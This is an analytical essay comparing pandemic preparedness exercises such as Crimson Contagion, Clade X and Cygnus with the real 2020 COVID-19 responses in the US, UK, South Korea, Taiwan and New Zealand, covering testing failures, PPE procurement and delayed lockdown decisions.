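In the exercise, states, hospitals and companies found the CDC's guidance on safe working and protective equipment useful. The CDC recommended that states delay the start of term by six weeks, but in many places local districts make that decision, and they chose differently. Chicago's health department estimated that closing the city's schools would cost roughly $40 million a week. States also worried about children whose only hot meals came from school. HHS found that states were less willing to follow the CDC's advice until they knew emergency money was coming.

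According to GAO, the White House and federal health officials gave the public conflicting information in 2020, and the CDC often changed its testing guidelines without a clear scientific explanation. In the August 2019 exercise, the CDC struggled with unclear messages and missing contact lists, but the White House did not contradict it.

Earlier exercises had similar strengths and blind spots. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. It closely reviewed 11 after-action reports on exercises and eight on real outbreaks, and found 155 weaknesses that crossed agency lines. Of these, 54 concerned coordination and 52 concerned the handling of information, while public messaging came up much less often. All three caused trouble in 2020, but officials had received far more warning from the exercises about coordination and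 information than about messaging.

### The missing 47 days

Crimson Contagion started 47 days after the first American case in its scenario, a point the real pandemic reached around March 7, 2020. The formal position was similar to the exercise's, since HHS had declared a public health emergency on January 31 and WHO would call the outbreak a pandemic on March 11.

Officials in the real pandemic were in a much worse practical position than the players in the exercise. The players had maps of confirmed cases by state, but in March 2020 officials knew little about where the virus was, partly because the CDC's first test kits had failed. The players also inherited some decisions, including a first recommendation on schools and the plan to use the stored vaccine.

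The late start also left out the period in which delay does the most harm. HHS warned that slow buying would let other countries take the available masks and drugs first. But no player had to decide, in the third week and with a handful of cases, whether to spend billions on equipment that the country might not need. An official who spends that money and turns out to be wrong can expect a hostile hearing in Congress. By day 47 of the exercise, that risk had largely gone because a catastrophe was forecast.

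Another early task was bringing Americans home from China. HHS and its agencies had never rehearsed this for a pandemic, although the Crimson Contagion scenario begins with sick travelers flying home from China. According to GAO, when the first evacuation flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, the HHS agencies there were confused about which of them was in charge.

Starting late also made some of the exercise's evidence harder to interpret. HHS conceded in a footnote that agencies would probably have sorted out the conference calls by day 47 of a real response. The confusion it observed was more typical of a response's first days, but the players already had the knowledge and declarations of the seventh week.

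### Buying in a panic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, by its chair Heather Hallett (2026), gives the fullest account of how British officials bought supplies in those early weeks. It covers protective equipment, ventilators and tests.

Britain had a stockpile of protective equipment meant to last 15 weeks, for use in hospitals only. For more, it relied on contracts with suppliers to deliver in an emergency. Officials activated the contracts on January 31, 2020, but demand rose around the world, supply chains broke down and the suppliers could not deliver. The company responsible for buying had no backup plan, and nobody in government had told it to make one. According to an analysis on March 19, England would run out of aprons and some types of mask in under two weeks. Staff at one local health body ordered gowns from Amazon on their own credit cards and claimed the money back.

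Ministers and officials then had to build a buying system while using it. Prices rose daily and sometimes hourly, and a buyer who paused to check an offer could lose it to another country. Hospitals hoarded ventilator equipment and bid against each other, which pushed prices up further. Buyers lacked good data on how much equipment hospitals held or how quickly they used it. Across the UK, governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and almost £10 billion of that was wasted.

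The public had answered an appeal for help with far more offers than officials could sort. Ministers and others pressed officials to deal with particular offers first. In response, officials set up the High Priority Lane, or VIP Lane. It was supposed to pick out the most credible offers, but it tended to favor suppliers with a connection to the government. Hallett accepts that the source of an offer is some evidence of its quality, since an established manufacturer deserves more attention than a volunteer offering to knit masks. But she argues that officials should have judged every offer by the same standards. She found favorable treatment of some suppliers but no corruption by ministers or officials.

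The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) attributes the lane to "a fundamental lack of readiness rather than ill-intention". Matt Hancock, then health secretary, defends it in The Independent's *Criticism of PPE contract system 'wholly naive', Hancock tells Covid inquiry*, saying that critics misunderstand the circumstances the country faced. Hallett largely agrees with him about the pressure but concludes that the government should not have set up the lane.

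Her finding on corruption is also incomplete, because the inquiry has held back its chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, to protect a criminal investigation. The company's contracts followed a referral through the lane, and Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds* puts their value at more than £200 million.

British exercises had raised the subject of protective equipment several times since 2003, but according to Hallett, none properly tested how the government would buy or distribute it in an emergency. Crimson Contagion got closer, since HHS foresaw that countries would compete for supplies, but none of its findings deals with hoarding, overbuying or favored suppliers. An organizer could stage the British problem with few resources by having a minister's office forward an offer of masks from an acquaintance and ask for an answer by the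 evening, while several hundred other offers wait unread.

An exercise that assumed total paralysis would also have been wrong, because it would have underrated what improvisation can achieve. Hallett credits the British buyers with obtaining equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded, though it came late and at a huge cost. Embassies found suppliers, and manufacturers at home responded well when the government asked for help.

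### Real agencies and stand-in leaders

The tabletop exercises with former officials mostly left out the confusion that was widespread in Crimson Contagion. The Clade X committee, for instance, never had to find out which office handled a request. Exercises with real agencies may reveal confusion that exercises with stand-ins miss, though this contrast alone doesn't establish that.

HHS's own series provides the best evidence for this and also shows what needs correcting. At an earlier 90-minute tabletop, senior deputies from the departments agreed that HHS would lead and would work with FEMA on briefings for senior leaders. Officials confirmed this at the seminar in May 2019. In August, HHS sent the National Security Council its briefing on the first day. On the second day FEMA also sent one, using its normal template and mailing list, and some of the information differed. Real officials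 took part in all three events, and they agreed whenever they discussed the arrangement. The problem appeared only when staff had to produce the document and followed their usual routines.

So real officials have to do the task in an exercise, not just attend. Cygnus, the British flu exercise, involved real agencies but did not properly test how they would buy ventilators, and it ended with a report that the means of obtaining ventilators and similar equipment were "robust". In March 2020 officials estimated that the health service could draw on 6,000 to 8,000 ventilators, while modelled estimates of the need ranged from 59,000 to 138,000 beds. Hallett concludes that the health department should have tested the buying system for ventilators much harder.

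Stand-ins saw more than the simple rule would predict, including disputes between agencies and with governors in Dark Winter and Clade X. Former cabinet members remember fights between leaders well, but they are much less likely to know that two departments have incompatible computer systems, and they cannot find out in a day of discussion.

The organizers of Crimson Contagion caused some of the confusion in the exercise. For example, the CDC did not use all its normal systems for sharing information, which partly explains why states felt uninformed. But GAO heard similar complaints about the real response in 2020 from a group of states, only some of which had taken part in the exercise, so most of the confusion was probably genuine. The auditors did not compare tabletop with functional exercises, so the case for having agencies carry out their tasks in an exercise, rather than just discuss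 them, rests on a few well-documented examples.

Neither type of exercise produced anything like the High Priority Lane. The officials in Crimson Contagion were confused about procedure, but the after-action report gives no sign that any of them had a supplier to favor or a minister to placate. Organizers who want such pressures have to write them in, for example by telling the staff who play absent companies and states to pursue those parties' interests. In its advice on school closures, HHS recommended in one sentence that future exercises examine the politics of managing a pandemic, but it did not explain how.

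## Detecting the outbreak

The players in Crimson Contagion and Clade X worked from counts of confirmed cases that they received as injects. In a real outbreak, producing those counts takes several steps. A doctor has to suspect the disease and take a sample, a laboratory needs a working test and permission to use it, and somebody has to collect the results and send them to the capital. The players were given the counts, so they never found out whether these steps would work.

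The organizers of Crimson Contagion did warn players that confirmed cases understated the epidemic. *CDC Drill Revealed Problems with Pandemic Response Last Year* (Altimari, 2020) quotes an exercise document that attributes the undercount to so many people being sick and not all of them having been tested. This kind of undercount happens at the height of an epidemic, when laboratories have a working test but cannot keep up. The players also had a forecast of total illnesses, so they knew roughly how large the problem was, whereas American officials in February 2020 had a count that was too low by an unknown amount.

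Some exercises, such as Vietnam's in 2018, covered detection. But Kelly Wroblewski, the infectious-disease director at the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who took part in Crimson Contagion, told Scientific American that laboratory testing was "often overlooked in these simulations". She had spent February 2020 dealing with test kits that did not work.

### How the CDC's test kits failed

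The inspector general of HHS, who audits the department and its agencies, reviewed the failure twice. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) covers the laboratory work, and *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) covers the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The CDC usually makes the first American test for a new disease and sends it to state and local public health laboratories. In early January 2020 the CDC gave the job to its laboratory for respiratory viruses other than influenza, which had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. That laboratory did research and had never been set up to manufacture test kits. The CDC's influenza laboratory had written procedures for the flu test it produced every year, but they only partly suited a coronavirus. The agency's general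 emergency plans did not cover developing a test.

On January 15 the lead scientist told managers that the work would need about 20 more people. About 13 came, some of them part-time. CDC staff told the auditors that the scientist had called other parts of the agency and pleaded for help, but that some teams had wanted to keep their own people together during the emergency. The lead scientist ended up managing the project, working on every stage of it and later looking for the fault.

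The laboratory also had no samples of the virus, so it needed artificial viral material to check that the test could detect it. Outside manufacturers could not start making the material for at least two weeks. The scientists turned to another CDC laboratory, which was already making the chemical ingredients of the kits. That laboratory normally kept the production of viral material and ingredients apart, because a trace of viral material in the ingredients can make a test react when no virus is present. Under pressure from the lead laboratory, it agreed to make both, using separate rooms and machines to limit the risk.

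The FDA authorized the test on February 4, a day after receiving the complete application, and the CDC began shipping kits on February 6. The auditors found that the CDC sent them out before it had finished its quality checks. G2 Intelligence's *CDC Knowingly Shipped Flawed COVID-19 Test Kits to Public Labs* summarizes a National Public Radio report based on the CDC's internal analysis. According to that report, a CDC scientist running the final checks on the day of shipping found that the kits might fail up to 33 percent of the time, and the agency sent them anyway.

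Each public laboratory had to check the kit before using it on patients, and these checks caught the problem. By Sunday, February 9, Wroblewski had received many messages from laboratories whose kits had failed the check. The next day the CDC told the FDA that ten laboratories had reported a problem. Two days later 26 had, out of more than 100 that had received kits.

Most of the trouble came from N3, one of the kit's four components. It was included to detect any virus in the SARS family, in case the new one mutated. The CDC supplied data showing that results were just as good without N3, and on February 26, sixteen days after the CDC first reported the fault, the FDA let laboratories leave it out.

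The FDA and the CDC did not fully agree on why the test kits failed. An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories concluded that the test's design was sound and that the kits had been contaminated during manufacturing. The CDC's own analysis did not determine whether the cause was contamination or an error in the process.

The CDC had a working test in public laboratories within two months of the first news from Wuhan, faster than in earlier outbreaks, so it would be unfair to treat the failure as simple incompetence. A tiny, understaffed research team did a manufacturing job in a hurry, with no written procedure.

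An influenza exercise would probably have missed this weakness even if it had included the laboratories, because the flu laboratory had the staff and the procedures. A coronavirus exercise would also have missed it if the scenario had simply announced that a test existed.

### Why other laboratories could not step in

A bad batch of kits would have mattered less if other laboratories had been free to use their own tests. Scientific American reported that scientists in Washington State, New York and California had begun checking alternative tests in late January, including a German design that WHO had circulated. But CDC officials insisted that laboratories use the CDC's test, and the FDA was not ready to authorize others.

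The FDA can issue an emergency use authorization, which allows a product onto the market with less evidence than full approval requires. On February 4, the health secretary made the declaration that allowed these authorizations for COVID-19 tests. The process was faster than full approval for manufacturers, but it added a step for hospital laboratories that had designed their own tests, because the FDA rarely required them to ask permission in normal times.

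Applicants also needed samples of the virus to show that their tests worked. In mid-February only certain developers, such as those qualified to handle live virus, could get them, and most of the others had to wait until mid-to-late March. In a later survey by the inspector general's office, 77 percent of the developers who had looked for such material said getting it was challenging or somewhat challenging.

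The CDC's test was the only one authorized in the United States until February 29. FDA officials did not realize how little testing was happening, because they dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories that ran the tests. They assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the CDC's test. Media reports made them doubt this, and on February 21 they asked the CDC, which replied that only seven were. The CDC added that those seven and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs.

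Three days later the Association of Public Health Laboratories wrote to the FDA's commissioner, asking him to let some of its members use their own tests at once. The FDA learned from this and other letters that many laboratories had not known they could apply for authorization. On February 29 the agency changed the rule. A qualified laboratory could now check its own test, notify the FDA and start testing, then send in a full application within 15 business days. That day the agency also authorized a test from New York State's health department.

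It is hard to say how much delay the old rule caused. Seven laboratories used the new freedom in the first week and 65 had done so by late March, so dropping the rule did not bring mass testing immediately. Contractors making the CDC's design added far more tests, shipping over a million in the first week of March and over ten million in the third. The FDA had approved that arrangement after the first kits failed, and an earlier contract might have saved more time than an earlier rule change.

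The FDA also had reasons for caution. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without any review. By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market, and some were bad enough that the FDA had to act against them.

The inspector general's office found that the government had no plan to fill the gap if the CDC's test failed. An exercise could have revealed this without any laboratory work. Organizers only had to tell the players in the second week that the CDC's kits did not work, then ask who was allowed to do what next. The players would have needed to know that the FDA did not talk to public laboratories, that most laboratories did not know they could apply, and that nobody could get samples. Most players would not have known this, and that would have been a useful finding.

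### Britain's good test and small laboratories

Public Health England, the national public health agency, developed a working test in January 2020. Even so, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) faults the country's preparations. According to Hits Radio's summary of the findings, *UK Covid Inquiry*, Britain's laboratory capacity was uncoordinated and too small, which led to a halt in widespread community testing by March. Policymakers then had little data on how the virus was spreading or what symptoms it caused.

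Britain could run 2,100 tests a day by March 8, 2020, around 5,000 by mid-March and 10,949 by March 27, according to a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The country had no large testing industry to call on, so the government had to build one or import tests. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary in 2020, agreed at the Inquiry in May 2025 that neither testing nor contact tracing had any capacity to expand "to industrial scale".

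Capacity grew fivefold in under three weeks once the government pushed for it, so the shortage was not inevitable. But the growth came after the halt, while ministers were deciding how far to restrict daily life.

A shortage of tests also distorts the case counts that officials receive, because confirmed cases can never exceed the number of tests. A country that runs 2,000 tests a day and gets one positive in ten will report 200 new cases a day, whether 2,000 or 50,000 people caught the virus that day. The share of tests that come back positive gives a clue, since it tends to rise when infections grow faster than testing. The daily count flattens when laboratories reach capacity, and officials who look only at that count may think the epidemic is slowing.

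Even the results that laboratories produced did not always reach the people who needed them. According to *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026), the UK's directors of public health, who run local services, had such poor access to real-time data that they struggled to tell whether their measures were working. They want figures down to postcode level.

Britain's focus on influenza may have made the gap in testing easier to miss. Flu passes quickly from person to person, so planners did not expect to stop it by finding each case, and doctors can treat most patients based on their symptoms. Officials who had practiced for flu had little reason to ask how many tests the country could run in a day.

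### South Korea

South Korea failed to contain MERS in 2015, after a traveler brought it back from the Middle East. The disease spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Afterwards the government created a way to approve tests quickly in an emergency, including tests made by private companies.

In late January 2020, when Korea had only a handful of cases, health officials met diagnostic companies and asked them to develop tests, promising quick approval. They approved the first company's kit on February 4, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's. A commercial manufacturer made the Korean kit and private laboratories could use it, while a government research laboratory made the American one, which went to public laboratories. By the end of February, Korean laboratories were running more than 10,000 tests a day, about five times as many as Britain could run a week later.

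On December 17, 2019, two weeks before Wuhan announced its cluster, specialists at South Korea's disease control agency also held a tabletop exercise, in which a family came home from China with an unexplained pneumonia. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the participants had to work out how to identify the cause and test for it. The players in Clade X did not have to solve this problem, because one line on a slide dealt with it.

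The reforms after MERS explain the success of Korea's response better than the exercise does, because five weeks of preparation before the first Korean case could not have produced an approval law or a diagnostics industry. Korean officials did say that the exercise helped, but they said so after the response had gone well. It probably helped the specialists recognize what they were seeing in January, when days mattered.

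A large outbreak in Daegu in the second half of February also gave Korean leaders an urgent reason to test. Scott Dowell of the Gates Foundation, a former CDC specialist who took part in several simulations, told Scientific American that places that did well, including South Korea, had "early, decisive action by their government leaders". The effects of testing and leadership are hard to separate here, because the decision to call in the companies was itself early and decisive.

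### Information that nobody had to produce

An exercise that gives players information cannot reveal that officials would lack it in a real outbreak. Organizers write the number of cases into the scenario so that players have something to discuss. In doing so they assume, without deciding to, that the laboratories, forms and telephone calls needed to produce the number would work. Since no player struggles to get the number, no evaluator records a problem with getting it.

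The after-action report can then mislead its readers. If the players respond well to the case count, the report will record a good response, and readers may conclude that the country can handle such an outbreak, when the exercise showed only that it could handle one it had already found. Experts who rated countries on paper made a similar mistake. The GHS Index praised America's "extensive commercial market" for tests shortly before the rules kept that market idle.

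FDA officials made much the same mistake in real life when they assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing, but they could discover the error by calling the CDC. Players in a tabletop who question a number on a slide can get an answer only if the organizers have prepared one.

Organizers could have included late or faulty tests in their scenarios even though nobody could have predicted the contamination in one Atlanta laboratory. Test problems are an obvious possibility with any new disease, and the players' decisions would depend on them. Organizers do have a fair reason for leaving such problems out. If they want cabinet members to argue about closing schools, they cannot spend the morning on laboratory chemicals, and players who know nothing about the outbreak have little to argue about.

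A modest change to the exercises would have exposed much of the problem. The organizers could keep one set of numbers for the epidemic and another for what the testing system could have found, and show the players only the second. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when the test kits fail, and infections double every four days. The CDC and the FDA took sixteen days to let laboratories drop the faulty component. After sixteen days in the exercise, 16,000 people are infected, but the players still see only a few dozen cases. They have to decide whether to act on that number, pay for more testing or assume the worst. When they ask for better figures, the organizers tell them how many laboratories are working and how long the answer will take. At the end, the organizers show them both sets of numbers.

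## Leaders and expert advice

Accurate case counts would have helped in 2020 only if leaders had acted on them, and the tabletop exercises assumed they would. In Clade X, the unseen president had always made a decision by the time the committee met again. Real leaders can put off deciding, as those in the United States and Britain did for weeks after the first clear warnings, while Taiwan and New Zealand acted when they still had few cases.

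### The White House from January to March 2020

On January 26, 2020, Tom Inglesby, an organizer of the exercises who had led the discussion at Event 201 three months earlier, gave one of the early public warnings in a 25-part Twitter thread about what the new virus required. According to Scientific American, he urged leaders to prepare for the possibility that nobody could contain it, and asked for vaccine development, more protective equipment and "very high numbers of reliable diagnostic tests". In the third week of January, President Trump had posted one reassuring tweet about the virus and around 40 about his impeachment, his rallies and defeating the Democrats. The government's only public measure at that point was to check travelers from China for symptoms at a handful of airports.

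On January 31, the administration declared a public health emergency, and the president barred most foreign travelers who had recently been in China. Similar bans had let cases through in the Clade X exercise. They can still buy time to prepare, but the White House did not ask Congress for emergency money until late February.

On February 27 Trump held up a copy of the GHS Index at a White House briefing and said, "We're rated number one." The virus was already spreading undetected across the country. The index was supposed to push governments to prepare, but Trump used it to reassure people.

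The CDC stopped giving press briefings in March. In July, four of its former directors wrote in The Washington Post that the administration had silenced the agency, revised its guidelines and undermined its authority. Trump also questioned the judgment of Anthony Fauci, an infectious-disease specialist and a leading scientist on the White House coronavirus task force. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) groups the United States with Brazil as countries whose leaders rejected scientific advice on masks and distancing and promoted unproved treatments.

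During the COVID-19 response, other officials lost CDC guidance they relied on. That guidance had been one of the strengths of Crimson Contagion, but it depended on the agency being free to give it, and nobody in the exercise tried to take that freedom away.

### The pandemic office that closed in 2018

Some critics trace the slow start to 2018, when the Trump administration broke up a White House office responsible for pandemic preparedness. Beth Cameron, who had led the office under President Obama, told Scientific American that it could have helped coordinate the response. Former Trump officials replied that the work had continued because they had merged the office's staff and duties into a larger directorate, which also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

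Both sides have an interest in their answer, and nobody can know how February 2020 would have gone with the old office in place. The testing failure best shows what the office might have changed. For eleven days after the first reports of faulty kits, the FDA did not ask how many laboratories could test. A White House official who worked only on pandemics might well have asked a week sooner.

Such an office seems less likely to have changed the president's mind. Cameron herself seemed to put the main fault elsewhere, saying the country had the right tools and "we aren't choosing to use them". Britain, a rough comparison, had a permanent secretariat for emergencies and a chief scientific adviser at the center of government, but it was slow too.

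### Britain's lost month

The British delay is the better documented of the two, because a public inquiry has taken evidence from the ministers, officials and scientists involved. The inquiry's report on political decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), came out in November 2025. It covers the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which control their own health policy.

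The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gathers outside experts to advise ministers in a crisis, first met on January 22, 2020. In January and February, Health Secretary Matt Hancock chaired COBR, the main crisis committee for ministers, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where it meets. He did so because the rules made his department the lead for pandemics. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, noted that Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a COBR meeting until March 2. That was 40 days after SAGE first met. Hallett thinks Johnson should have taken over as chair no later than February 18.

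In her statement accompanying the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month". By then scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing many more serious illnesses there than Chinese officials had reported. All four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch it. Hallett complains that nobody sped up the response, though she does not argue that the governments should have locked down that month.

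The governments moved slowly for several reasons. The health department misleadingly assured colleagues that the country was ready, and many people already believed it was. Tests were scarce, so officials could not see how far the virus had spread. Baum and colleagues add that politicians and civil servants were preoccupied with leaving the European Union.

The scientists' advice to ministers was itself slow to become specific, partly because SAGE's experts had no clear statement of the policy's goals or of which measures ministers would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, one of the modelers, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdowns closely because he could not tell whether politicians would accept "such radical measures". Meanwhile, the politicians were waiting for the modelers. In the Clade X exercise, by contrast, staff gave the committee options and had already worked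 out the drawbacks of each.

SAGE's advice became blunt in mid-March. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that SAGE had believed infections were doubling every six or seven days, until new data showed they were doubling every three (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023). After seeing the data, SAGE advised bringing in the remaining measures as soon as possible. On March 16 the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and to stay at home if anyone in their household had symptoms. On March 23 it ordered a lockdown.

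The response in autumn 2020 is hard to reconcile with the view that British ministers acted within about a week of clear advice, roughly as the exercises assumed. By then the governments had more tests, better data and the experience of the spring, and scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* records that the Welsh Government was advised on October 5 that it needed further restrictions and began its two-week "firebreak" 18 days later. In Northern Ireland, advisers asked for six weeks of restrictions and politicians agreed to four. The UK government chose weak rules for England despite warnings, then locked the country down on November 5. Only Scotland moved quickly, with strict local measures, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Hallett calls the repeated failings "inexcusable".

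### A committee for short emergencies

COBR works well for a terrorist attack or a flood. Ministers and officials meet, share what they know, agree who does what, and go back to their departments after a few days. Hallett reports that by March 2020 people inside the government doubted that COBR could "bear the weight of the whole-of-government effort" that the pandemic needed, and no other structure was ready to take over.

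On March 16, the day of the first nationwide restrictions, the UK government set up four groups of ministers, for health care, public services, the economy and international matters. Their subjects overlapped, and they got in each other's way. Vallance found it unclear how scientific advice was reaching them. Hancock chaired the health group, which was meant to check his own department's work. Munira Mirza, who ran the prime minister's policy unit, worried that the department was overwhelmed and that the group gave ministers little chance to examine the department's handling of ventilators and protective equipment. Michael Gove, a senior minister, agreed that there was "a danger in having a department mark its own homework".

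Johnson said later that he had set up the four groups to delegate decisions, but that so many were difficult and sensitive that they came back to him anyway. In May the government replaced the groups with two committees, one for strategy and one for operations, supported by a task force. Vallance thought the new system was more sensible and that the officials in it learned to ask better questions. Hallett describes a toxic and chaotic culture at the top of the government at the time, which would have made any set of committees less effective.

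In Clade X, the same committee held all four meetings, which covered four months of simulated time. During COVID-19, the British government replaced its main decision-making structure twice in about two months.

Northern Ireland had recently rehearsed its emergency system while planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union, and more than 800 civil servants had trained for it. Officials decided to activate the system on March 16, 2020. By the next day only one person had volunteered to run its central hub, which did not open until March 26. Hallett does not explain why so few came forward, but the exercise had evidently not shown whether people would turn up for a different emergency.

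In March 2026 a government minister said that the crisis structures had already changed after the Inquiry's first report, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that tracks Westminster proceedings.

### What a week costs

If infections double every *d* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* days. The table uses the three-day doubling time that SAGE recognized in mid-March and its earlier, longer estimate.

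| Delay | Growth if infections double every 3 days | Growth if they double every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| 14 days | 25 times | 5 times |
| 21 days | 128 times | 11 times |

A minister who trusted the old estimate of the doubling time and waited two weeks would have expected infections to grow fivefold, but they would have grown 25-fold. Halving the doubling time squares the growth over the same period.

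Delaying a lockdown also makes it longer. Suppose a lockdown halves infections every two weeks. Undoing a fivefold rise takes a little over two halvings, or about 33 days, so a government that delays a lockdown by a week may gain seven days of ordinary life and then need an extra month of restrictions. Hallett relies on this logic when she says that, if the measures of March 16 had come earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter and conceivably unnecessary.

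The formula is crude because it holds only while people keep meeting equally often. In reality, people start avoiding each other when the news frightens them, whatever the government does.

### The 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known number is its estimate of how many deaths the delay caused. The Inquiry wrote in its executive summary that modeling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after March 16 would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to July 1, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The percentage came from a published model and from Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London. The Inquiry calculated the number of deaths itself.

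In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, who heads Britain's statistics regulator, objected that words like "established" in the Inquiry's Module 2 report hid the uncertainty in any model (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). He had also asked Ferguson what the model assumed, and he objected that the report's summary described only an earlier lockdown. The model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown forward by a week, to around March 9 and March 16. An earlier lockdown alone would presumably have saved fewer people than the two changes together, but neither Humpherson nor the Inquiry estimated the difference.

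Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied the same day under the same title. Connah (2026) conceded that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the full report more carefully said an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He did not think the point about the voluntary measures changed the position, and he stressed that Hallett had based her finding about timing on all the evidence and used the model as an illustration. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page now notes the exchange beside the report. Humpherson had made clear that he was not questioning the conclusions, but others did. Johnston (2026) reported for GB News, in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, that two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, had accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as settled fact.

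The estimated 48 percent cut in deaths is smaller than the table would suggest. It means that the week's delay roughly doubled deaths, which corresponds to a doubling time of about seven days, while three-day doubling would have multiplied infections by five. Part of the gap probably comes from people who had begun to keep apart before the government asked them to, and part from travelers who would have kept bringing the virus in. The simple formula therefore overstates the effect of one week's delay in 2020, and the 23,000 figure describes a slightly different week from the one the Inquiry described. The conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives is more certain than either number.

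Most witnesses at the Inquiry thought the lockdown came about a week late, according to *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, an allAfrica article by one of the witnesses. Hancock thought it was three weeks late. An exercise organizer who has to decide the effect of a one-week delay would do better to give players a range, perhaps two to five times as many infections, than a single death toll.

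### Taiwan and New Zealand

Advocates of preparedness exercises often point to Taiwan. After SARS killed more than 70 people there in 2003, the government mapped out its emergency-response network and held an outbreak exercise every year for the next 17 years. J. Stephen Morrison, who directs global health policy at CSIS, told Scientific American that the Taiwanese had "practised, practised, practised". When the first COVID-19 cases appeared in mainland China, Taiwan's response system started up quickly. By early August 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from the disease.

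New Zealand's success usually gets a different explanation. Baum and colleagues mention the strong leadership of the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, particularly her clear and sympathetic way of speaking to the public and her respect for evidence. The country closed its border to almost all foreigners on March 19, 2020, and began a full lockdown late on March 25, two days after Britain. But New Zealand had about 200 confirmed cases and no deaths, while more than 300 people had already died in Britain. New Zealand therefore acted weeks earlier in its epidemic than Britain did.

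Both places are islands, and islands can close their borders. New Zealand is also remote, which gave it more time to watch other countries. Geography clearly helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Britain is an island too, though a busy air hub, and kept its borders open. Vietnam shares a long land border with China and had very few deaths in 2020.

Memory of an earlier epidemic fits Taiwan's success well, and it also fits South Korea's, given that country's experience of MERS. It does not explain the success of New Zealand, which SARS barely touched. Good leadership fits every successful country, but people tend to judge leadership good after seeing the results. Baum and colleagues compared a handful of countries and wrote in January 2021, with much of the pandemic still to come, so their list of causes is better read as plausible suggestions.

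It is impossible to say how much of Taiwan's result came from its exercises, because SARS prompted the exercises and also left officials with the memory of an epidemic. Morrison himself questioned whether simulations alone can make policymakers pay for better public health, or whether they have to live through an epidemic first. Still, it seems reasonable to think that the yearly exercises taught newer officials how to respond to an outbreak, since many of those who fought SARS could have retired in the seventeen years that followed. American players mostly got one morning or one day of practice, and their country had no SARS epidemic to remember.

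### Was it reasonable to wait?

Hallett acknowledges that leaders in early 2020 began without the data they needed and that there was "often no right answer or good outcome". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023), Hancock said that none of his living predecessors had dealt with anything on this scale. Recent alarms had also passed with little harm to rich countries. The United States saw few deaths from MERS or Ebola, which Inglesby thinks may have given its policymakers a false sense of security. Closing schools at every warning since 2003 would have done a lot of damage without any benefit.

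Waiting for better information, though often sensible, works badly against something that doubles every few days, because convincing evidence arrives so late. If one infected person in a hundred dies, about three weeks after catching the virus, then roughly 100 people had caught it three weeks before the first death. If infections double every three days, the total has reached about 12,800 by the day of that death. A leader who waits for deaths before acting is therefore relying on evidence that is three weeks out of date.

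The objection also treats all action as equally disruptive. Uncertainty was a good reason not to lock down in February, but it was also a strong reason to prepare for a lockdown. Without closing anything, governments could have paid for more tests, found out how much protective equipment hospitals held, and written a lockdown plan. If the virus had died out, these steps would have wasted some money and officials' time. According to Hallett, none of the four British governments had planned for a lockdown, and when the lockdown began, none had a strategy for ending it.

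In autumn 2020, missing information was a much weaker excuse for acting late, because governments knew how the virus spread and had already seen one wave. Three of the four British governments were still late, so something else was holding them back.

### When leaders have other things to weigh

Leaders may have had some legitimate reasons to hesitate. SAGE's advice covers only scientific matters, and ministers answer to voters for everything else. The lockdowns also did great harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) records its lead lawyer opening the hearings on decision-making with a list that included a surge in mental illness, damage to a generation's education, untreated disease and a 10 percent fall in GDP in 2020. A prime minister who hesitates before ordering a lockdown isn't necessarily incompetent.

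A writer in UnHerd (2025) complains that Hallett left out peer-reviewed cost-benefit studies which find that the harms of lockdown far outweighed any plausible benefit. The writer also thinks she contradicts herself by saying she does not advocate lockdowns and then regretting that Britain did not impose one sooner. Hallett does reject the view that the lockdown of March 23 was wrong, on the grounds that without it infections would have led to an unacceptable loss of life. But her two positions are compatible if early, milder measures could have made a lockdown unnecessary. If the critics are right about the harms of lockdown, the case for taking those milder measures in early March is even stronger. The Inquiry witness who wrote for allAfrica also believes that Britain could have avoided lockdown, and was surprised by how little was said at the hearings about how to do so.

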